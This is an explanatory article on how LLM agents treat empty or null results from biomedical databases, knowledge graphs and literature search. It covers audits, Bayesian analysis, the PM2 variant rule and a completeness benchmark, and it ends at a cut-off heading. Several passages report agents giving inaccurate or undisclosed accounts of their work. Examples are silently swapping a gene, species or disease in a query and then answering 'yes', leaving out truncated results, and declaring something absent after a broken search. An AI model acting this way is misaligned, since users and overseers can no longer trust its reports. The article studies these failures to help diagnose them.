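# How LLM agents behave when biomedical tools return empty or null results

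## What can an empty result from a biomedical tool mean?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text from patterns it learned in training. An LLM agent is an LLM that can use external tools. It sends a request (a tool call) to a database, search engine or program, reads the result, and then either sends another request or writes its answer. Biomedical researchers use these agents to look up genes, variants, drugs, clinical trials and papers, partly because a model's training stops at a fixed date and its memory for details is unreliable.

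Biomedical tools often return an *empty result*, which is a response that reports no error and contains no matching records, or a *null field*, which is a blank in a record that the tool did find. In either case, the agent can change the query, fall back on its prior knowledge (what it learned in training), or conclude that the thing it looked for does not exist. Which of these is sensible depends on why the tool returned nothing, and the tool's response usually doesn't include the reason. Few researchers have deliberately fed empty results to biomedical agents and measured what the agents do next, so much of the evidence comes from studies of tool failure and missing evidence in other fields.

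### One lookup, from question to answer

*TxAgent* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that answers questions about drug treatment. One example is a request for protein targets in breast cancer. None of the agent's tools takes a disease name and returns proteins, so the agent needs two lookups. It writes a short line of reasoning and calls `get_disease_id_desc` with the disease name. The tool returns the disease's code in the Experimental Factor Ontology (EFO), a catalogue that gives each disease a fixed identifier. The agent then searches its toolbox for a tool that links diseases to proteins, picks `get_associated_targets`, passes it the EFO code, and receives a list of proteins with scores. It ranks the proteins by score and, once it has an answer, calls a tool named Finish, which ends the loop.

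*ToolUniverse* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the toolbox behind this agent has grown from 211 tools to more than 2,700 as of July 2026. Every tool has a plain-language description and a list of its inputs and outputs with their data types. To call a tool, the agent gives its name and arguments. The software checks that the arguments have the right type and structure before running the call. If loading, checking or execution fails, the agent receives a descriptive error message and can revise its request.

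An identifier of the right type can pass all of those checks even if it matches nothing. Suppose the first lookup in the breast cancer example had returned the code of an obscure subtype that the target database does not use. The second call would be well formed and would run, and the agent would receive an empty list with no error.

Two layers of software usually sit between the agent and the database, and either can drop information. The API is the programming interface that the database's owners maintain. The wrapper is a small program, often written by someone else, that turns the agent's call into an API request and trims the reply to something a model can read.

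### Three kinds of source

Gene and variant databases store records under identifiers. ClinVar, for example, collects reports from laboratories and others on human genetic variants and their relation to disease. An empty result from such a database means that no record matched the identifier or search term in the call.

Knowledge graphs store facts as linked pairs of entities, such as a drug and the protein it acts on, or a protein and a pathway it belongs to. To search one, the agent writes a query in a language such as Cypher or SPARQL that describes a pattern of links. An empty result means that no part of the graph fits the pattern, which can reflect how the agent wrote the query as much as the biology.

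Literature search matches words, or their meaning, against papers. It is less likely to come back empty, because a loose search nearly always finds some paper. A list of irrelevant papers can therefore be the closest it gets to an empty result.

Agents tend to use several sources at once. *DeepEvidence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can turn one drug query into parallel lookups in KEGG (pathways), ChEMBL (compounds), openFDA (drug labels) and Open Targets (links between genes and diseases). It also describes such resources as different in structure, constantly changing and poorly aligned with one another. If only one of the four lookups comes back empty, the result may reflect a fact about the drug or only how that resource files it.

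### Why a lookup comes back empty

| Cause | Where the fact stands | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| No such fact exists | Nowhere | Empty list |
| Nobody has recorded it yet | In the world, not in the source | Empty list |
| Wrong identifier or alias | In the source, under another name | Empty list |
| Wrong species or filter | In the source, outside the filter | Empty list |
| Graph query that does not fit the graph | In the graph, on a path the query misses | Empty list |
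| Truncation | In the source, past the cut-off | A list without the record |
| Null field | Possibly elsewhere in the same source | A record with a blank |
| Outage that the wrapper converts into an empty list | Unknown | Empty list |

Six of the eight causes produce the same response, so an agent that sees only the returned list cannot tell them apart, however capable the model. What the agent can justifiably infer from the list depends on how complete the source is.

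Recording lag is easiest to see with new drugs. Gao and colleagues show TxAgent answering a question about Bizengri, a cancer drug that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in December 2024, a year after the underlying model's training data ended. The lookup worked because openFDA already held the label. If the agent had run the same call shortly before the label was added, it would have received an empty result, and the model would have had no knowledge from training to correct the impression that the drug wasn't approved.

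#### Names and identifiers

An empty result can mean that the database lists the record under a different name. *BIORESEARCHER* (Kinas, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a protein that scientists write as "Topo-I", "topo1", "topoisomerase I" or "TOP1". Its identifier is CHEMBL1781 in ChEMBL and ENSG00000198900 in the gene database Ensembl, and different databases index it under different names. A search for "Topo-I" can therefore return an empty list from a database that lists only "TOP1". Diseases pose the same problem because they have at least four competing coding conventions.

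Models are not good at converting between these codes from memory. *MetaBench* (2025) tests LLMs on metabolomics, the study of small molecules in cells and tissues. One item asked for the KEGG code of the compound that the Human Metabolome Database lists as HMDB0004148. The right answer is C13691. Eleven models got it wrong, with answers such as C00092 and C02500, which have the form of a KEGG code. Without web search, no model scored above 0.87% on mapping identifiers across databases. With search, five models scored between 20% and 41%, and GPT-5 scored highest.

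Those models date from 2025, and newer ones do better at a related task. In tests by Kinas and colleagues, which include resolving entity identifiers, GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort passed about 68% of the questions on entities and ontologies, and the small GPT-5.4-mini passed 26%. Their own system, which has dedicated components for the job, passed 85%. These results don't establish a trend, because the benchmarks differ and Kinas and colleagues were testing their own product. But GPT-5.5 still failed about a third of these basic naming questions, so many lookups could fail only because the name is wrong. An invented code in the right format may also belong to a different compound, in which case the agent receives a valid record for the wrong molecule instead of an empty result.

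#### Species, filters and search terms

*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) reports that the pathway database Reactome uses two numbering systems for organisms. Its content service can take the standard taxonomy number for humans, 9606, but its analysis service, which handles operations such as comparing species, requires Reactome's own number, 48892. An agent that sends 9606 to the analysis service makes an error that would look correct to most biologists.

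An empty result can also mean that the query had one word too many. Singh and colleagues asked an agent to find studies in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, with "FDAAA 801 violations" (FDAAA 801 is the section of US law that requires sponsors to report trial results). The agent searched for the whole phrase and got an empty response, because the search term that works is "FDAAA 801". Anyone who took the empty response as the answer would conclude that no sponsor had broken the reporting rule.

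#### Graph queries that run and match nothing

Knowledge graphs add another way to fail, because the model has to write queries that match the graph's schema, the list of entity types and links it contains. *CypherGuard* (Chen and Ozsoy, 2026) studied this with general-domain graphs, on subjects such as films and basketball, so its findings apply to biomedicine only by analogy. In one example, the graph stores a link from each film to its director. A query that reverses the link's direction is valid Cypher and runs without an error, but it returns zero rows. The same happens when a query uses the label "Film" where the graph has "Movie", or searches for "lincoln" where the stored value is "Lincoln". Chen and Ozsoy sorted the errors they saw into 32 types, 28 of which don't stop the query from running.

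A query that returns rows can also be wrong. When a model counted the countries that have diplomatic relations with Germany, it counted each one twice because the graph stores every such relation in both directions.

*Open Biomedical Knowledge Graphs at Scale* (2026) reports a small test in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote queries for 40 questions over three connected graphs covering drug interactions, pathways and clinical trials. Of the 40, 34 succeeded. Three of the six failures followed links that do not exist in the schema, one confused an exact text match with a partial one, and one misused a variable. The paper lists the sixth as a "correct empty result", which apparently means that the query was sound and the graph held nothing to match it. Six cases are too few for percentages, but a user who saw only the output of the failed questions would have had trouble telling the true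 absence from the query errors.

Retrying a query can show that the first one was wrong, but repeated empty results don't establish that the data are missing. *MetaboT* (2025) describes a multi-agent system for metabolomics graphs that writes and runs a new SPARQL query when the first returns nothing. If the new query returns rows, the paper attributes the first failure to a badly constructed query. If it also returns nothing, the paper leaves open whether the graph lacks the data or the second query is also wrong.

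#### Truncation and outages

Truncation usually gives the agent a list that looks complete. The Electron Microscopy Data Bank (EMDB) holds more than 61,000 structures, but Singh and colleagues found that searches through its wrapper stop at 1,000 rows. Nothing in the returned list marks it as partial. If a search matches the whole bank, an agent that looks for a structure in those rows checks less than 2% of the entries and will miss most of the structures in the bank.

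A server outage normally produces an error, which an agent can distinguish from an empty result. *BioInsight* (2026), a multi-agent system for interpreting protein data, is designed to handle the two differently. When Open Targets or the drug–gene interaction database DGIdb returns no records for a protein, the system draws no conclusion about therapeutic relevance. When an external API is unavailable, it falls back where possible on cached responses or a narrower search. This works only if the underlying software reports the outage. A wrapper that catches a timeout and returns an empty list, a common programmer's shortcut, hides the outage from the agent. *No Results Is Not Absence*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, lists two more conditions that reach an agent as the same empty list: an index that lags behind the system of record, and an access rule that hides rows from the account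 the agent runs under. The post argues from examples in customer support and software and presents no measurements of its own.

### An audit of fifteen biomedical databases

The ToolUniverse audit that Singh and colleagues published in September 2026 is the most systematic look at these faults in biomedical tools. They looked for silent failures, in which a call appears to succeed but returns incomplete or altered information without notifying the agent or the user. They treated each lookup as a chain of four links (the agent, the wrapper, the API and the underlying database, which they call the tool) and asked at which link the information went missing.

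The researchers randomly sampled 63 databases in ToolUniverse. For each one, a coding agent running Gemini 3 Flash compared the manuals, website, API documentation, release notes and known bug reports, and listed places where they disagreed. Each disagreement became a candidate failure with its own test query. The queries used real identifiers and made ordinary requests, such as asking for every field in a given protein's entry. The researchers never told the agent to check whether its results were complete, because they wanted to see what it did unprompted. The agent under test ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model. If the first run failed, the researchers ran four more queries on the same candidate failure. Otherwise, they ran two more.

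An LLM judged the runs. Two of the authors then repeated and checked 198 test cases by hand, and the published figures cover only those. The cases come from 15 databases, which ToolUniverse reaches through 104 wrappers:

- variants and their clinical meaning: ClinVar, ClinGen, CIViC
- trial registries: ClinicalTrials.gov and its European counterpart CTIS
- pathways and metabolism: KEGG, Reactome, BiGG Models
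- proteins and peptides: InterPro, AMPSphere
- gene expression and regulation: Expression Atlas, ChIP-Atlas
- electron microscopy: EMDB, CryoET Data Portal
- bacterial and viral genomes: BV-BRC

Singh and colleagues confirmed a failure in 91 of the 198 cases, or 46%. In seven databases more than half of the test cases failed, with Expression Atlas highest at 75%. They assigned the failures to seven loci:

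| Locus | Where information goes missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L1 Tool limitation | The database itself lacks or blurs it | ChIP-Atlas files the phosphorylated form of the protein SMAD3 under plain SMAD3 |
| L2 API gap | The website has a function and the API has none | ChIP-Atlas offers differential peak analysis only on its website |
| L3 API partial gap | The API has the function but omits fields or filters | BiGG Models returns a null organism for one of its models |
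| L4 Wrapper gap | The API has a function that no wrapper exposes | No wrapper returns AMPSphere's overall statistics |
| L5 Wrapper partial gap | The wrapper drops fields that the API returns | The ClinVar wrapper omits which submissions count towards a variant's overall classification |
| L6 Agent usability gap | The agent cannot use a usable response | No confirmed case |
| L7 Agent interpretation gap | The agent misreads the response | The agent took a ChIP-Atlas score of 500, a logarithmic measure of significance, for a raw count |

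The API layer accounts for 52 of the 91 failures, the wrapper layer for 25, and everything else for 14. The authors could not place three cases. The most common type of issue was missing data or missing fields (38 occurrences), followed by faults in searching, filtering or ranking (20), missing functions (8), mismatched or ambiguous data (6), misinterpretation by the agent (5), and poor error handling or a false report of success (4). One case could count under several types.

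A null field can mean that the value exists but the endpoint the agent queried doesn't return it. BiGG Models is a collection of computer models of metabolism, each of which describes the reactions in a particular organism. When a program requests the details of one model, iRC1080, through the API, the organism field comes back null, although BiGG's own website shows the organism in its search results.

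A careful reader would not take that blank as the answer, since a metabolic model has to be a model of something. Other blanks in the audit are harder to interpret. The ClinicalTrials.gov wrapper reports success and returns empty outcomes for trials where the website displays "No Results Posted". Without that notice, the blank could mean either that the trial has posted no results or that the request failed to fetch them. In Expression Atlas, the field for an experiment's project can be empty even for experiments from well-known collections such as ENCODE. In the CryoET portal, the publication field can be null for a dataset that has an associated publication. An agent that took either of these last two blanks as the answer would be wrong, even though the database's website has the correct information.

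Singh and colleagues also noticed that the agent generally told the user about loud failures, such as a refused login or an unavailable API, but often didn't mention silent ones, such as results that a wrapper limit may have cut short. This is a qualitative observation, without counts, from testing one small model with one tool at a time. A plausible explanation is that the agent can repeat an error message, but a list that stops at row 1,000 comes with no message.

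The authors call the results illustrative and warn against reading the proportions as typical of agents and tools in general. Every test case began as a suspected fault, so the 46% is not the chance that an ordinary lookup fails. The authors also write in one passage that they chose the 15 databases at random from the 63, and in another that they chose them for their documented candidate failures, which suited closer study. If the second account is right, the sample is skewed further towards failures.

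The division between loci is also imprecise. The paper attributes the blank outcomes in ClinicalTrials.gov to the API but describes them as something the wrapper does. It classifies a CryoET field that the wrapper omits as a misreading by the agent. It also puts the "FDAAA 801 violations" search under L7, although the agent sent a bad request and did not misread the accurate reply. None of the seven loci covers a fault in the call itself. I would therefore trust the broad finding, that most of the confirmed faults arose before the agent read anything, more than the exact split of 52 and 25.

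### Lookups that fail in the agent's own call

Demirhan, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied faulty calls in *Error Analysis of Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning in LLMs on NeurIPS CURE-Bench Challenge*. They analyzed the logs of their own entry in CURE-Bench, a 2025 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in which agents used tools to answer questions about drug treatment. Their entry reached an accuracy of 0.696 on the hidden test set. Across 2,079 questions, they counted 342,515 calls that failed because they lacked a required parameter, as when an agent calls a drug-label tool without naming a drug. These made up more than 99% of all failed calls.

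That is about 165 failures per question. Answering a question about a drug should not take 165 separate lookups, so the agent, or the software around it, most likely sent nearly the same faulty call repeatedly. The total therefore reflects how one system behaved and should not be used as an error rate for agents in general.

Another entry in the competition had similar problems. Cofala, Schrader and colleagues (2025), in *MedAI*, worked with TxAgent and saw it call functions repeatedly because it had formatted the parameter names incorrectly. It also chose the wrong function when better ones were on its list, and some of its calls did not return the expected information. The researchers give no counts, but they report that retrieval failures often caused later reasoning errors.

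Demirhan and colleagues also found that 154 of 155 repeated questions received a different answer letter the second time. This is weak evidence that the agent changed its medical answers, because listing the options in a different order would produce such a figure. Instability alone is unlikely to explain it, since random guessing among four options would repeat the same letter about a quarter of the time, far more often than once in 155.

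A missing parameter normally produces an error. In ToolUniverse, for instance, the argument check should reject the call and return an error message that the agent can act on. A wrong value, such as an outdated alias or a species number from another service, passes the same check, and the call can succeed but return no records. A log that marks only rejected calls as failures will count these calls as successes.

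## When is a missing record evidence that something is absent?

An empty result is evidence of absence only to the extent that the lookup would have found a record if one existed. Someone missing from an airline's full passenger list had no seat on the flight, but someone missing from the list of passengers who ordered a vegetarian meal may well have been on board.

### Closed-world and open-world assumptions

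Database researchers call treating anything a source does not record as false the *closed-world assumption*, and treating it as unknown the *open-world assumption*. Which one fits depends on the question as well as the source. An empty result from a correct ClinVar query shows that ClinVar has no record of a variant, but not whether the variant causes disease.

For questions about biology, a curated gene database usually calls for the open-world assumption. Curators add entries as they review the evidence, so a missing gene is often one they haven't reached. One example is ClinGen, a US-based consortium that rates the evidence linking genes to diseases. In *ACGS Best Practice Guidelines for Variant Classification in Rare Disease 2024*, which UK diagnostic laboratories use, Durkie, Cassidy and colleagues (2024) count more than 1,750 genes that ClinGen has rated at moderate strength or above.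 They don't rule out other genes, but expect the laboratory to check the evidence for those itself. The closed-world assumption fits a narrower kind of gene database, such as an official register of approved gene symbols. A symbol missing from the current register is not approved, because a symbol is approved by being listed there.

Knowledge graphs also require the open-world assumption, since they contain only what their builders loaded. But graph query languages follow the closed-world assumption and treat a missing link as one that doesn't exist. A count of missing links returns zero, and a filter for "no such link" accepts every entity that lacks one. An agent that queries a graph for drugs with no link to liver damage will therefore get both drugs that researchers tested and found safe and drugs that nobody has tested.

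Searching a literature index gives the weakest grounds for a negative answer, because a search normally returns only the top-ranked results. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking whether any paper at a conference, across all its tracks, had a certain phrase in its title. The answer is unknown if the phrase is missing from the top 20 results of a keyword search, but it is no if the phrase is missing from the official index of every title. Even a complete official index of the main track leaves the answer unknown, because the question also covers the other tracks.

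The two assumptions can lead to very different conclusions from the same data. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write general encyclopedia articles from memory and another model check the claims against Wikipedia. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, the second model found that Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and didn't settle the other 30.5%. Under a closed-world assumption, almost a third of the claims would count as false. Some of the unsettled claims probably are false, but the lack of evidence in Wikipedia can't show which ones.

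### How far an empty lookup lowers the probability

Most biomedical sources hold some of the true facts in their field and lack others. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much an empty result from such a source is worth. Let *p* be the probability, before the lookup, that an association exists (between a gene and a disease, say). Let *r* be the chance that the lookup finds an association that does exist, and *f* the chance that it returns one that does not. After an empty result, the probability that the association exists is:

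$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

The numerator is the chance that the association exists and the lookup missed it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that there is no association and the lookup correctly returned nothing.

Suppose an agent looks up 1,000 gene–disease pairs, of which 300 are real associations (*p* = 0.3), in a source that never returns a false association (*f* = 0). If the source returns 95% of the real associations (*r* = 0.95), it misses 15 of them and returns nothing for the other 700 pairs, so 15 of the 715 empty results, or about 2%, are missed associations. If it returns only 40% (*r* = 0.4), it misses 180, and 180 of the 880 empty results, or about 20%, are missed associations, though the agent receives the same empty list in either case.

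The closed-world assumption amounts to setting *r* to 1, which makes the probability zero. If *r* = 0 and *f* = 0, the lookup always comes back empty and the probability stays at *p*.

If an association has a high prior probability, an empty result from a good source can still leave a substantial chance that it exists. With *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.95, that chance is 31%. The blank organism field in BiGG Models is the limiting case. Every model has an organism, so *p* = 1 and the blank is no evidence that the organism is absent.

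*r* depends on whether the source holds the record and whether the query finds it. If a database holds 95% of the true associations, and an agent uses a name the database recognizes 68% of the time (roughly GPT-5.5's pass rate on the entity and ontology questions of Kinas and colleagues), then *r* is about 0.65, and the probability after an empty result is 13% instead of 2%. These numbers are illustrative. An agent seldom has a measured *r* for its tool, and a wrapper that silently cuts off results can push *r* well below what a user would guess from the size of the database.

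The false-positive rate *f* matters less for most database lookups, but it can matter for a loose literature search. Suppose a search returns some paper for 90% of real associations and also for 80% of pairs with no association. With a prior probability of *p* = 0.3, an empty result leaves an 18% chance that the association exists. If the search never returned papers for pairs with no association, that chance would be 4%.

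### Repeated queries and independent sources

A second query to the same index is worth less than a query to an independent source, because both queries miss whatever the index never held. Suppose that *r* = 0.4 because an index holds half of the true associations and a query finds 80% of those. With *p* = 0.3 and *f* = 0 as before, a second empty result has these effects:

| What the agent does after the first empty result | Probability that the association exists |
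|---|---|
| Stops | 20.5% |
| Repeats the same query | 20.5% |
| Queries the same index under another name | 18.2% |
| Tries every possible name in the same index | 17.6% |
| Queries an independent source with *r* = 0.4 | 13.4% |

The third row assumes that the new name has its own 80% chance of working. Even a perfect set of names cannot bring the probability below 17.6%, because half of the true associations are not in the index. The independent source has its own chance of containing them.

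An agent that sent one query five times and counted each empty result as new evidence would arrive at 3%, when the correct figure is still 20.5%. Durkie and colleagues tell laboratories to use each item of evidence only once, which prevents this mistake. An empty result from a second database also adds little if both databases load their records from the same submissions, because both can lack the same records.

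A *positive control*, a search for a record known to be in the database, can show whether a query works, but only if it uses the same filters as that query. *“Not found” is not “does not exist”*, a 2026 blog post on rajiv.com, describes an agent that searched a workplace chat system for an event, got nothing, and reported that the event never happened. The agent had put a person's display name in a field that required an ID, and the system returned an empty list instead of an error. The agent had run a control without that field, so the control succeeded and didn't reveal the fault. For a gene lookup restricted to one species, a useful control would be a search, with the same restriction, for a gene that the database is known to hold for that species. Even a successful control doesn't show that the database holds everything the question covers.

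The post also gives a case where an empty result is conclusive. Its author built a collection of four short messages and searched for the word "alpha" in one channel on one date. The search returned nothing, while a control search with the same channel and date found the expected message. Because the program had read all four messages, the empty result shows that no message in the collection matches, though matching messages could still exist elsewhere.

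### PM2: when absence from a database counts as evidence

Clinical genetics has a formal rule for drawing a conclusion from a missing record. It comes from a 2015 guideline for deciding whether a genetic variant causes an inherited disease. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) wrote the guideline jointly with the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). Laboratories check the variant against 28 criteria, each with a direction (pathogenic or benign) and a strength. Under criterion PM2, a variant's absence from population databases is evidence that it is pathogenic. If the disease is recessive, meaning that it requires two faulty copies of the gene, PM2 also applies when the variant is extremely rare in those databases.

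A variant that reliably causes a rare, severe disease can't be common in the general population. The usual source of data on how common a variant is is the Genome Aggregation Database (gnomAD), whose version 4.0 has data from 807,162 people. Each person carries two copies of most genes, so the database covers about 1.6 million copies. If one copy in 100,000 carried a variant, gnomAD should contain it about 16 times, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in a million. An empty result is therefore strong evidence that the variant is rarer than one in 100,000, if the people sampled resemble the population in question. Durkie and colleagues warn that gnomAD represents some subpopulations poorly.

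This reasoning also requires adequate coverage, meaning that the sequencing machine read that position in the DNA enough times to detect a variant if one is present. Most people in gnomAD had only their exome (the part of the genome that codes for proteins) sequenced, and only 76,215 had their whole genome sequenced. At a position that the exome data miss, the expected number of sightings of the same one-in-100,000 variant falls from 16 to about 1.5, and the chance that the database lacks it rises to about 22%.

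Durkie and colleagues accordingly tell laboratories not to apply PM2 in regions of low coverage, or to types of variant that current sequencing tends to miss, such as large or complex insertions and deletions. *Performance of ACMG-AMP variant interpretation guidelines among nine laboratories* (Amendola 2016) lists much the same restrictions. An agent that reports a variant as "absent from gnomAD" without checking coverage at its position has not met the condition for using PM2.

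Rarity is still only weak evidence of harm, because most rare variants are harmless. Laner (2026), in *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification*, multiplies the odds that a variant is pathogenic by 4.33 for moderate evidence, PM2's original level, and by 2.08 for supporting evidence. If a variant starts with a 10% chance of being pathogenic, PM2 raises that chance to 32% at the moderate level and 19% at the supporting level.

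Durkie and colleagues report that in 2020 ClinGen recommended lowering PM2 to supporting by default. This reduces PM2 from two points to one in the points version of the guideline. A variant needs six points to count as likely pathogenic, so one that had exactly six with PM2 drops to "uncertain significance", a category that doctors should not use for clinical decisions, according to the guideline.

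The UK laboratories kept PM2 at moderate after testing a lower weight on 210 variants that they had used PM2 to classify as likely pathogenic. In the same test, they applied new weights to computer predictions for missense variants, which swap one amino acid in a protein for another. Sixty-four of the 210 variants fell to uncertain significance. These included 11 of the 105 missense variants, for which the new prediction weights made up for much of the loss, and 53 of the other 105, for which only PM2 had changed. The test shows how many classifications depend on the weight given to one absence, but not which weight is correct, because nobody checked which of the 64 variants cause disease.

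The two weights may not last. *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification* (Biesecker, Rehm and colleagues, March 2026) described a successor guideline that was still in preparation. Laner lists whether PM2 is appropriate among the questions the new guideline is meant to settle.

Under PM2, a variant's absence from gnomAD counts as evidence that the variant is pathogenic, but an agent can easily mistake the empty result for a lack of evidence against the variant. ClinVar holds only variants that someone has submitted, and none of the 28 criteria gives weight to a variant's absence from it.

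### A benchmark for judging completeness

Min and colleagues built CROWN-QA, a benchmark that tests whether language models can tell when a fact's absence from the evidence justifies a negative answer. Each item pairs a question with a passage that does not contain the fact in question. The model must answer CERTIFIED_NEGATIVE (the evidence justifies a "no") or UNKNOWN. CERTIFIED_NEGATIVE is correct only when the evidence is complete within its scope and that scope covers everything the question asks about. This is stricter than many practical decisions require. If a source contained 95% of true associations, the correct answer would still be UNKNOWN, even where an empty result left only a 2% chance that the association exists.

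The main part of the benchmark has 2,500 pairs of synthetic items from five domains, one of which is medical contraindications. The items in each pair have the same question and listed facts, and differ only in how the text describes its coverage. In one pair, the question is whether a fictional conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both items list the same three titles, but in one they come from the conference's "master index" and in the other from its "highlights digest". In half of the pairs, the item whose correct answer is UNKNOWN has incomplete evidence. In the other half, its evidence is complete but covers the wrong scope, such as a different period or only part of the collection.

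The study tested Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B. All three are small models, so the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. The models had no tools and judged evidence already in the prompt. An agent has to make the same judgment after a lookup returns nothing.

A model can fail in either direction. *Over-closure* is answering CERTIFIED_NEGATIVE when the evidence doesn't justify it, and *under-closure* is answering UNKNOWN when the evidence is complete. Each cell below gives the over-closure rate and then the under-closure rate, in percent:

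| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
| Rule stated | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Rule + step-by-step reasoning | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
| Rule + "if uncertain, answer UNKNOWN" | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
| Rule + review of its own first answer | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |
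| Certificate | 20.4 / 14.0 | 13.3 / 11.0 | 55.6 / 1.9 |
| Certificate + step-by-step reasoning | 24.6 / 4.0 | 17.6 / 6.6 | 40.3 / 1.6 |

In the certificate, the model records the scope of the question and the coverage of the evidence, then marks whether the evidence is complete for the question. The researchers convert that mark into one of the two answers.

With the plain instruction, all three models over-closed more often than they under-closed. Even this instruction told the models to judge whether the absence justified a negative answer, a hint that an ordinary user's question would not contain. Gemma got both items right in only 23% of pairs, slightly below the 25% expected from coin flips.

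Stating the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning worked best for Haiku and Gemma, which got both items right in 80% and 71% of pairs. Qwen did best with the certificate plus reasoning, at 72%. Compared with the rule alone, telling the models to answer UNKNOWN when uncertain reduced over-closure in all three but increased under-closure, and for Qwen the increase was larger than the reduction. Reviewing their first answers led Qwen to reject 42% of the complete evidence and Gemma to over-close more. When certificates were wrong, the first mistake was most often in the description of what the evidence covered.

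The models did worst when only the type of source indicated that the evidence was incomplete, as with the "highlights digest". With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Qwen correctly answered UNKNOWN on 16% of these items, Haiku on 22% and Gemma on 7%. Min and colleagues assigned the correct answers by rule, without human annotators, so these figures depend on the assumption that a "briefing summary" is incomplete and a "system of record" is complete, which some readers would hesitate to accept. Even so, these items are probably the closest in the benchmark to a real tool response, which typically gives a source and a list of records without mentioning what is missing.

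A smaller part of the benchmark uses real documents, and there too the models handled incompleteness better when the text disclosed it. The researchers showed the models partial lists of titles from conference proceedings. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Qwen answered UNKNOWN for 67% of these lists, Haiku for 28% and Gemma for 3%. The researchers also used the Highlights page of US drug labels, which includes a statement that it does not contain all the information needed to use the drug. With the same prompt, the three models answered UNKNOWN for 85% to 100% of these pages.

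The prompt still made a large difference on drug labels. With the plain instruction, Haiku answered UNKNOWN for only 19% of the Highlights pages, despite the statement on them, and stating the rule raised this only to 20%. Qwen had the opposite problem. When shown the whole relevant section, it correctly answered CERTIFIED_NEGATIVE 25% of the time with the plain instruction, 9% with the rule, and 95% with both the rule and step-by-step reasoning.

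These questions are about the wording of a label, not the drug's pharmacology. For example, one is whether the Warnings and Precautions section of an atropine label contains the exact phrase "Impaired Renal Function". A correct CERTIFIED_NEGATIVE shows that the phrase is missing from that section, but it doesn't show whether atropine is safe for a patient with kidney disease.

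## Do agents change their queries without justification?

An agent often has good reason to change its query after an empty result. In the "FDAAA 801 violations" search, for example, dropping the last word would have fixed the problem. But a new query can also be about something else, and the agent may then answer as if it had asked the original question.

An agent changes its query when it alters the search term, identifier, filter, species or database. The change is *unjustified* if nothing in the task or the tool's responses supports it and the answer doesn't disclose it. A good change raises *r* in the formula for empty results, which is the chance that the lookup finds an association that exists. A bad change makes the lookup test a different association, so the result is little evidence about the original one.

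### One gene–disease lookup, two courses

Suppose a user asks whether a database links the gene JMJD3 to Kabuki syndrome, a rare developmental disorder. The agent searches for the pair and gets an empty list.

In the justified case, the agent looks up JMJD3 in the register of gene symbols and finds that the current symbol is KDM6B. It searches for KDM6B with Kabuki syndrome, then with the disease's other name, Niikawa–Kuroki syndrome, and gets two more empty lists. It then searches for KDM6B alone and finds one record, for a different neurodevelopmental disorder. The agent reports that it found no link to Kabuki syndrome under either name of the gene or the disease, but that the database links the gene to another disorder. The user can therefore see that the last search was broader than the question.

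In the unjustified course, the agent makes one of these changes and answers "yes" without mentioning it:

| What changes | New query | What the query could return |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | KDM6A and Kabuki syndrome | A genuine record, because KDM6A is a known cause of the syndrome |
| Species | The mouse gene Kdm6b | Developmental defects in mice that lack the gene |
| Disease | KDM6B and any neurodevelopmental disorder | The record for the other disorder |
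| Relation | Genes that act on the same proteins as a Kabuki gene | KDM6B, because it has much the same function as KDM6A |

The first change is probably the hardest to catch, because the two symbols differ by one letter and a reader who checks the citation will find a real record about Kabuki syndrome.

Even a well-supported change can lead to the wrong gene. *Beyond GeneGPT* (Chen, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2025) describes two such cases from a benchmark of genomics questions. One question asks for the official symbol of "TFA", which is the official symbol of one gene and an alias of another. The question meant the alias, but the database ranked the gene officially named TFA higher, and the model chose that gene. Another question asks for the official symbol of "GalNAc-T4". The model answered GALNT4, while the benchmark expects POC1B-GALNT4, the gene whose alias has exactly that capitalization.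 GALNT4 is a defensible answer, so anyone scoring query changes must first decide which aliases count.

An agent with two candidate genes can search for and report both, or it can ask the user. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025) introduces a benchmark for agents that query hospital records. It treats clarifying vague questions and resolving mismatched terms as parts of the agent's job. For instance, a doctor may write "Lopressor" when the database has only the generic name, metoprolol tartrate.

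Some evidence from outside biomedicine suggests that agents seldom ask users for clarification. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites work by Deng and colleagues in which search agents rarely did so when queries were ambiguous. It also cites a benchmark on which search agents noticed factual errors more easily than ambiguous names. In *Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (2026), a graduate student complains that the models made assumptions about the research approach and acted on them without checking. The student was also surprised that the models seemed to refuse to admit that the answer wasn't in the literature they could access. This is one person's impression.

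Some biomedical systems change the query by design. *Conversational No-code, Multi-agentic Disease Module Identification and Drug Repurposing Prediction with ChatDRex* (2025) describes a system that looks for new uses for existing drugs in a knowledge graph called NeDRex. If the graph has little or no information, the system searches Semantic Scholar, an index of scientific papers, and an LLM splits the question into three narrower ones. This is a sensible fallback, and the final answer cites its sources. But readers can't tell from the citations that the graph had little or no information, so the answer would have to include that separately.

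### The nearest evidence: retrieving virus sequences

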